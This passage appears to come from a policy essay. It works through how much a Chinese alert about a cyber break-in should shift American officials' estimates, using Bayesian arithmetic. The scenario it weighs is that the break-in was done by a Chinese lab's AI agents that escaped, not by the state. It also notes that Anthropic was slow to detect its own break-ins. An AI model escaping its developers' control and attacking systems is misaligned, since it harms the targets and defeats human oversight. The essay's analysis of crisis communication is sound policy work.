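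How much an alert could achieve depends on whether the other side believes it. Suppose American officials trace a break-in to China and think there is a 60% chance that the state ordered it and a 40% chance that a Chinese lab's AI agents escaped. If Beijing would send an alert after 80% of accidents and a false one after 10% of its own attacks, an alert should raise the officials' estimate that the break-in was an accident from 40% to 84% (0.32 / 0.38). If Beijing would send a false alert after half of its attacks, the estimate should rise only to 52% (0.32 / 0.62).

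Silence from China would also be evidence, and in the first case it would cut the chance of an accident to about 13% (0.08 / 0.62). But Anthropic took about three months to notice the first of its own break-ins, and a Chinese lab could be just as slow. The Chinese government would then have nothing to report and would look guilty, and the United States might retaliate for an accident that the Chinese government didn't know about.
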